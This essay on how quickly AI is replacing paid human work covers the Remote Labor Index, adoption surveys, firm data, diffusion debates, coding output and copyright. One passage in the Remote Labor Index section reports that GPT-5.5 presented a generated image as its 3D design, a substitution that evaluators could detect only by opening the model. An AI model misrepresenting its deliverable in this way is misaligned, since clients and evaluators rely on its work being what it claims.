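In every row, AI earns almost nothing for a long time and then takes over quickly. The ratio of AI's sales to human-made sales grows at an increasing rate. A Fisher–Pry curve holds that rate constant, so one fitted to the early years would predict the takeover too late.

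The waiting time is much less certain than this pattern suggests. Narayanan and Pace offer 1 and 0.05 as rough starting values for g and δ, which would put the threshold twenty years away. That is far too long for content writing on Upwork, where the number of posts had probably halved within about two years of ChatGPT's release. A more general version of the model allows for such cases by giving each task its own starting σ. In that version, progress can also slow down. If σ rises with the square root of time, a ten-year wait becomes a hundred-year one.

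The model also leaves out responses that could delay a takeover. Illustrators can cut their fees, and buyers can hire a person who uses AI. Narayanan and Pace acknowledge both omissions, along with possible shortages of data and energy. More fundamentally, the model assumes that σ will keep rising until it passes 1, which someone who believes in strong bundles would dispute.

Higher education is their example of a market below the threshold. Open universities have taught for a fraction of the usual price for decades, and the internet cut the cost of distributing lectures to almost nothing, but most students still chose traditional universities. A degree there also includes years spent with people of the same age and the contacts that result.

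### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of how fast AI is changing as a substitute for human work. It contains 240 projects, such as product animations, floor plans and web games, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The average project had taken a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI's score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

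| Date | Best score | System |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The first systems often failed in basic ways. Some delivered corrupt files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported the score of 41.3 percent. No substitute in the older industries changed so much so soon after its release. Downloads, for example, got faster between 1999 and 2000 but otherwise changed little.

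Part of the increase came from better test conditions. The original systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the later setup, which had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise the first one's work. But conditions probably don't explain the latest jump, because Anthropic lists the previous model in the Fable series at 17.9 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent.

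In the July tests, AI was no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. It took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but it still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Forecasters therefore can't assume that AI will take small commissions before large ones.

An AI that scores 41 percent is still far from replacing 41 percent of freelancers. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. Clients also need to know which of the AI's deliveries are good. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model, and an evaluator could discover the substitution only by opening the model. An automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. Someone therefore still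 has to check the AI's work, and for now people do this better than the automated judge.

Brand and Burnham expect that AI that scores high on such tests will lead people to delegate and check more work, but won't replace whole jobs, because each test project comes with complete instructions and office work rarely does. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the research organisation Epoch AI tried AI on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and research planning. The leading models met 65 percent of Epoch's criteria on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the one that scored 41.3 percent on the freelance projects, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

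### Customers decide differently from employers

These results are consistent if either an employer or a customer can decide to switch to AI. An employer who wants to replace a worker has to cover the whole bundle of tasks, including the meetings and the half-explained requests. A customer buying a finished picture or a homework answer doesn't care how the seller organised the work. Chegg's employees may well have had jobs whose tasks belonged together, but that didn't protect them once students stopped paying for the answers.

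Businesses that sell something a customer can generate, judge and use alone will therefore probably halve in less time than past industries took. Salaried jobs with strong bundles could easily take longer, and may never halve. Many professional firms sell both kinds of work, so a single forecast date for "law" or "design" will leave out most of what happens.

Mazeika and colleagues give a reason, similar to Amodei's, why even a strong bundle might offer only temporary protection. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. AI with general abilities could learn those jobs too.

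Their index can't test this claim because its projects are a fixed collection of past work. Newer kinds of project on Upwork could test it, since they combine tasks in unfamiliar ways. The calculator is still a reasonable precedent if freelancers keep that work for years, but it is the wrong one if AI starts completing the work soon after clients begin paying for it.

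## How fast AI spreads, compared with earlier technologies

The music, video rental and newspaper industries declined partly while households were still getting online. If people take up AI faster than they took up the internet, a forecast based on those declines will predict disruption too late. But a fast rise in users can also make disruption seem closer than it is, because someone can use AI every day without anyone losing a sale or a job.

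### Computers, the internet and AI at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the fairest available comparison of how fast generative AI, the PC and the internet spread. In 1984, US government surveyors began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. The economists asked Americans aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI in August and November 2024. They measured each technology's spread from the launch of its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

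AI and the computer spread at a similar pace at work at first. After two years, 26.5 percent of workers used AI for their jobs, while computers had reached 25 percent after three. The gap was much larger outside work, where 34 percent of people used AI, while only 5 percent had used a computer at home by 1984.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports later rounds of the same survey, which put AI further ahead.

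| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 1981 | April 1995 | November 2022 |
| Use for work | 25% after 3 years; about 44% after roughly 11 | No separate figure | 26.5% after 2 years; 40.5% after nearly 4 |
| Any use | 20% after 3 years; 70% after 22 | 20% after 2 years; 60% after 7 | 39.6% after 2 years; 60.8% after nearly 4 |

The tracker gives inconsistent figures for AI use at work in August 2026, with a headline figure of 40.5 percent but about 44 percent in its comparison with computers. Computers took three times as long as AI to reach the higher figure, and AI is well ahead of them on either one.

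Growth may be slowing, though. Overall use rose 10 percentage points in a year to 54.6 percent, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). It was 62 percent in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, and about a point lower in August. Work use was already about 41 percent in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Other surveys differ on whether work use is still rising. Gallup reports a continued increase, while Hartley and colleagues report a decrease, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Estimates of the level also vary widely. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues) cites 21 percent of workers from Pew for September 2025 and 50 percent from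 Gallup for the end of that year.

AI probably spread quickly at first because it runs on devices and networks people already had. A household that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware, and one that wanted the internet in 1996 needed a modem and a subscription. By 2022, nearly 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with internet access, and ChatGPT was free to use.

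A low price also makes the user count a weaker sign of benefit. An office that bought computers in 1984 must have expected a return on them, while an employee can open a chatbot out of curiosity. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates of use at work don't imply equal benefits.

### Scaling the old timelines

AI reached 60 percent of working-age Americans in 3.75 years, while the internet took 7 years to reach the same share of the population. A forecaster could multiply the timelines of past digital industry collapses by the ratio of the two, about 0.54.

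| Past case | Years from start date to revenue halving | Scaled | Unscaled forecast | Scaled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | 11 | 5.9 | 2033 | Late 2028 |
| Video rental | 13 | 7.0 | 2035 | Late 2029 |
| Newspaper advertising | 18 | 9.6 | 2040 | Mid-2032 |

Adjusting the old delay for AI's faster spread is probably better than ignoring the difference, but it assumes that the whole delay depended on how many people were online. When internet use reached 60 percent in 2002, music revenue had been falling for three years, while newspaper advertising revenue was still three years from its peak. Both industries faced the same level of internet use, so most of the difference between them must have come from something else. A recession and publishers' debts also affected newspapers' decline, and faster uptake of chatbots wouldn't bring the next recession forward.

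### Hours of use

Counting users also doesn't measure how much they use the technology. In late 2024, about a third of the people who used AI for work did so every workday, and only 32 percent spent an hour or more on it on the days they used it. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted between 1 and 5 percent of all American work hours and saved time equal to 1.4 percent of all work hours. By August 2026, the tracker's figures were 5.3 percent for hours assisted and 2.1 percent for time saved.

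Dividing the share of working time saved by the share of workers who use AI shows that the average user saved about 5.2 percent of their working time in August 2026, or two hours in a 40-hour week, compared with 5.4 percent in late 2024. Much better models seem to have brought in more users without saving the average user any more time.

I would be wrong to read too much into that stability, a cautious economist might add, because the figures rest on users' own guesses.

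Recent adopters of AI may also have less use for it than the first users did, which would hide gains among experienced users. Hours an AI agent works unattended may not count as hours of use.

No one measured hours of computer use in 1984 in a way that allows the same comparison. Secretaries were among the first to get computers, which is why more working women than men used them that year. Many secretaries probably typed for much of the day, so computers could well have been ahead of AI at the same age in hours of use.

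Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but the share passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six. AI use did not pass 70 percent for any single task.

Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure scores would predict. The economists suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills, or that privacy and compliance rules hold them back. People with more freedom over how they work used it more than predicted. This matters for forecasts of displacement because people have been slow to use AI in some of the jobs it could most easily do.

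AI use may still grow without new users. Experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and people whose work included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. This pattern is consistent with learning to use AI taking effort once, after which each further use is easy.

The same survey casts doubt on some of the evidence about jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Edlich and Slok, and the Yale team all relied at least partly on records of chatbot conversations to judge where people use AI. The software that sorts those conversations has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so a lawyer revising a contract can be counted as an editor. The software labels more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that official descriptions list only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers.

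### What firms report

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. The share using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Use had passed the top of that range by October, so businesses slightly underestimated how quickly they would adopt it.

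Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the bureau's survey up to October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with fewer than five. Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and measured use jumped when it began asking about any business function. In October 2026 an executive order led it to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question, which could disrupt the series again.

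Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms in four countries used AI, and the consulting firm McKinsey reported 88 percent. Baily and colleagues attribute most of the gap between McKinsey and the Census Bureau to McKinsey's sample, which leans heavily towards large corporations. Neither figure is wrong, but the Census Bureau's better represents the typical business.

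Weighting by employment raises the bureau's figure. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in no more than three business functions.

### Deployment, adoption and displacement

Verschuere and Cameron, who work for the trading adviser Liminal Capital, separate three speeds that a single survey figure tends to blur:

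- **Deployment rate:** how fast firms put AI tools in workers' hands.
- **Adoption rate:** how fast workers and firms redesign their work so that the tools bring real gains.
- **Displacement rate:** how fast AI goes from assisting workers to replacing them.

Most of the "adoption" surveys above measure something close to deployment. Suppose an accounting firm gives a chatbot to all 100 of its employees, who use it to tidy up emails. Deployment is complete, and nobody has lost a job. A second firm gives AI agents to two of its 100 employees, who rebuild invoice processing around the agents, and then dismisses ten clerks. A survey of users would find adoption 50 times higher at the first firm.

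Firms' own reports so far provide very weak evidence of displacement. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 percent reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Two years later, when far more businesses used AI, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 percent.

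Those answers could miss much of AI's effect on jobs. A firm that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as one that hires a single assistant. The question also covers only the business's own use of AI, so a company like Chegg, which lost customers to chatbots, could dismiss most of its staff and still truthfully answer that its use of AI had made no difference.

Executives in the four-country survey predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 percent over three years, whereas employees expected a rise of 0.5 percent. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that firms' gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting.

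Verschuere and Cameron expect AI to eliminate far more jobs, about 20 million in the United States in the long run. They agree that displacement "has barely begun", but also estimate that the most exposed sectors have 2.9 million fewer jobs than if their pre-pandemic trend had continued. AI probably didn't cause all of that gap, because other events also affected hiring after 2020. Their forecast also assumes that better models won't raise the ceiling for each sector, such as 68 percent of the work in information, technology and finance. Their employer may own shares in AI companies.

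### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for a slow spread in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their reasons, several of which concern models much weaker than today's.

One concern is reliability. A model that passes the bar exam has shown that it can recall law, which is only part of what lawyers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest, but that judgement now looks wrong. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply. The concern about reliability holds up better,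 because those task lengths are the ones at which a model succeeds half the time, and few employers would hand over a day's work at that success rate without checking the result.

Tacit knowledge is another obstacle. Much of what an organisation knows about how it does things isn't written down, so a model can't learn it from text. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee, which supports this. An agent with access to a firm's messages and meetings might learn much of this knowledge, but privacy and security rules may block that access.

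Reorganisation takes time as well. Electricity could power factories in 1882, but owners had to rebuild them around electric motors before output rose. This argument has held up best so far. The average user's time savings have barely changed in two years, and most executives see no effect on productivity. Soto and colleagues explain that speeding up one task may do little for a firm if the delay lies elsewhere in the process.

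The evidence on regulation is more mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals and regulators cautious. Yet 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all businesses. Finance, also heavily regulated, is among the sectors that use AI most. Many of these firms may use AI for paperwork or marketing but not for diagnoses or loan decisions, so regulation may limit which tasks AI is used for more than it delays adoption.

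Most of these obstacles slow an organisation's own use of AI but do much less to keep its customers from leaving. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that law firms will take decades to rebuild themselves around AI, some of those firms could lose their simplest work to chatbots within a few years.

### The case that AI is different

Robusto (2025), an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* that economists expect too little disruption because they treat AI like steam or electricity. Steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies, meaning they kept improving and found uses across the economy. Robusto calls AI a "dynamic" general-purpose technology, distinguished by its pace, pervasiveness and plasticity, or how easily people can adapt it to new tasks after its introduction.

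Robusto estimates the years from a technology's main breakthrough to widespread adoption: about 70 for the steam engine, 30 for electricity, 12 for the internet and 5 for generative AI. The last two estimates end when the technology had only just reached the general public. The internet's 12 years run from its technical standard in 1983 to 1995, and generative AI's five years run from the research paper behind modern language models to 2022. If widespread adoption means use by 60 percent of people, the internet took 19 years and AI about 9. AI still spread twice as fast, but the gap is proportionally smaller than in Robusto's estimates.

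AI's plasticity is the more important part of the argument. Developers can retrain a language model for a new job, whereas a steam engine did the job it was built for. Like Mazeika and colleagues, Robusto argues that AI could learn the jobs that displaced workers move to, so forecasts that count on new occupations to offset job losses would be too optimistic.

Adaptable AI might also speed up its own adoption. Firms had to fit their work to earlier machines, but a capable agent could learn a firm's procedures and write the software that connects it to old records. Second Thoughts raises this as a likely reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It adds that start-ups could adopt AI first and take business from cautious rivals, as Uber did with taxi companies.

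Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms, which gives some support to the second route. There is less evidence that AI makes its own installation easier. If it did, small firms without technical staff should benefit more than most, but in October 2026 they were still little more than half as likely as large firms to use it. AI use grew by seven percentage points in eleven months, which is quick, but slower than one would expect if each round of adoption made the next much easier. However, agents capable of this work are recent, and the survey counts firms that use any AI, so it could miss growth within a firm, such as from one use to fifty.

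### More code, but few more releases

Fast adoption of AI should appear first in programming, because programmers like new tools, their work is already digital, and a computer can test much of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But developers with a target to meet can split one change into two, so the value of their work may not have doubled.

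Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Verschuere and Cameron also use, shows how both numbers can be true. If a task takes up a share p of a process, and a tool makes that task s times as fast, then:

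speed of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a 180 percent increase in coding activity means coding is 2.8 times as fast, and coding was about 36 percent of the work, the whole process speeds up by 30 percent. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. This is a rough illustration, since more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding.

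Slow growth in releases doesn't necessarily protect programmers. In this example, a firm that didn't want more releases could produce its present number with 23 percent less labour. Whether it cuts staff depends on how much more software its customers want, and the flat downloads suggest they may not want much more. If AI becomes good enough at reviewing code, the remaining 64 percent of the work would start to shrink too.

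### Copyright

Copyright law could slow the spread of AI by making it more expensive or forcing some products off the market. American courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original.

The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) describes mixed rulings. In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' copying for training was fair use, though one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains unsettled.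 Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of separate claims over pirated books received final approval in July 2026. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

Courts have more leverage over AI companies than they had over file sharing. When courts closed Napster, its users moved to networks with no central index to shut down. The leading AI companies are large, easy to find and able to pay. Their users could still switch to open models, which anyone can download and keep running whatever a court decides. But fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI use open models, according to March 2026 polling cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). That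 share would probably rise quickly if a ruling made the popular chatbots worse or much more expensive.

If the AI companies lose in court, they would more likely end up paying for licences than shutting down, as eventually happened in music. Licence fees would raise the price of AI and give publishers some income, but the money would go to the copyright owners, who are often not the people who did the work. The law can slow substitution most where an AI product competes directly with the material it was built from, as ROSS's did with Westlaw. It helps illustrators much less, because copyright protects only particular pictures, and a client who wants any competent picture would be just as happy with one from a fully licensed model.
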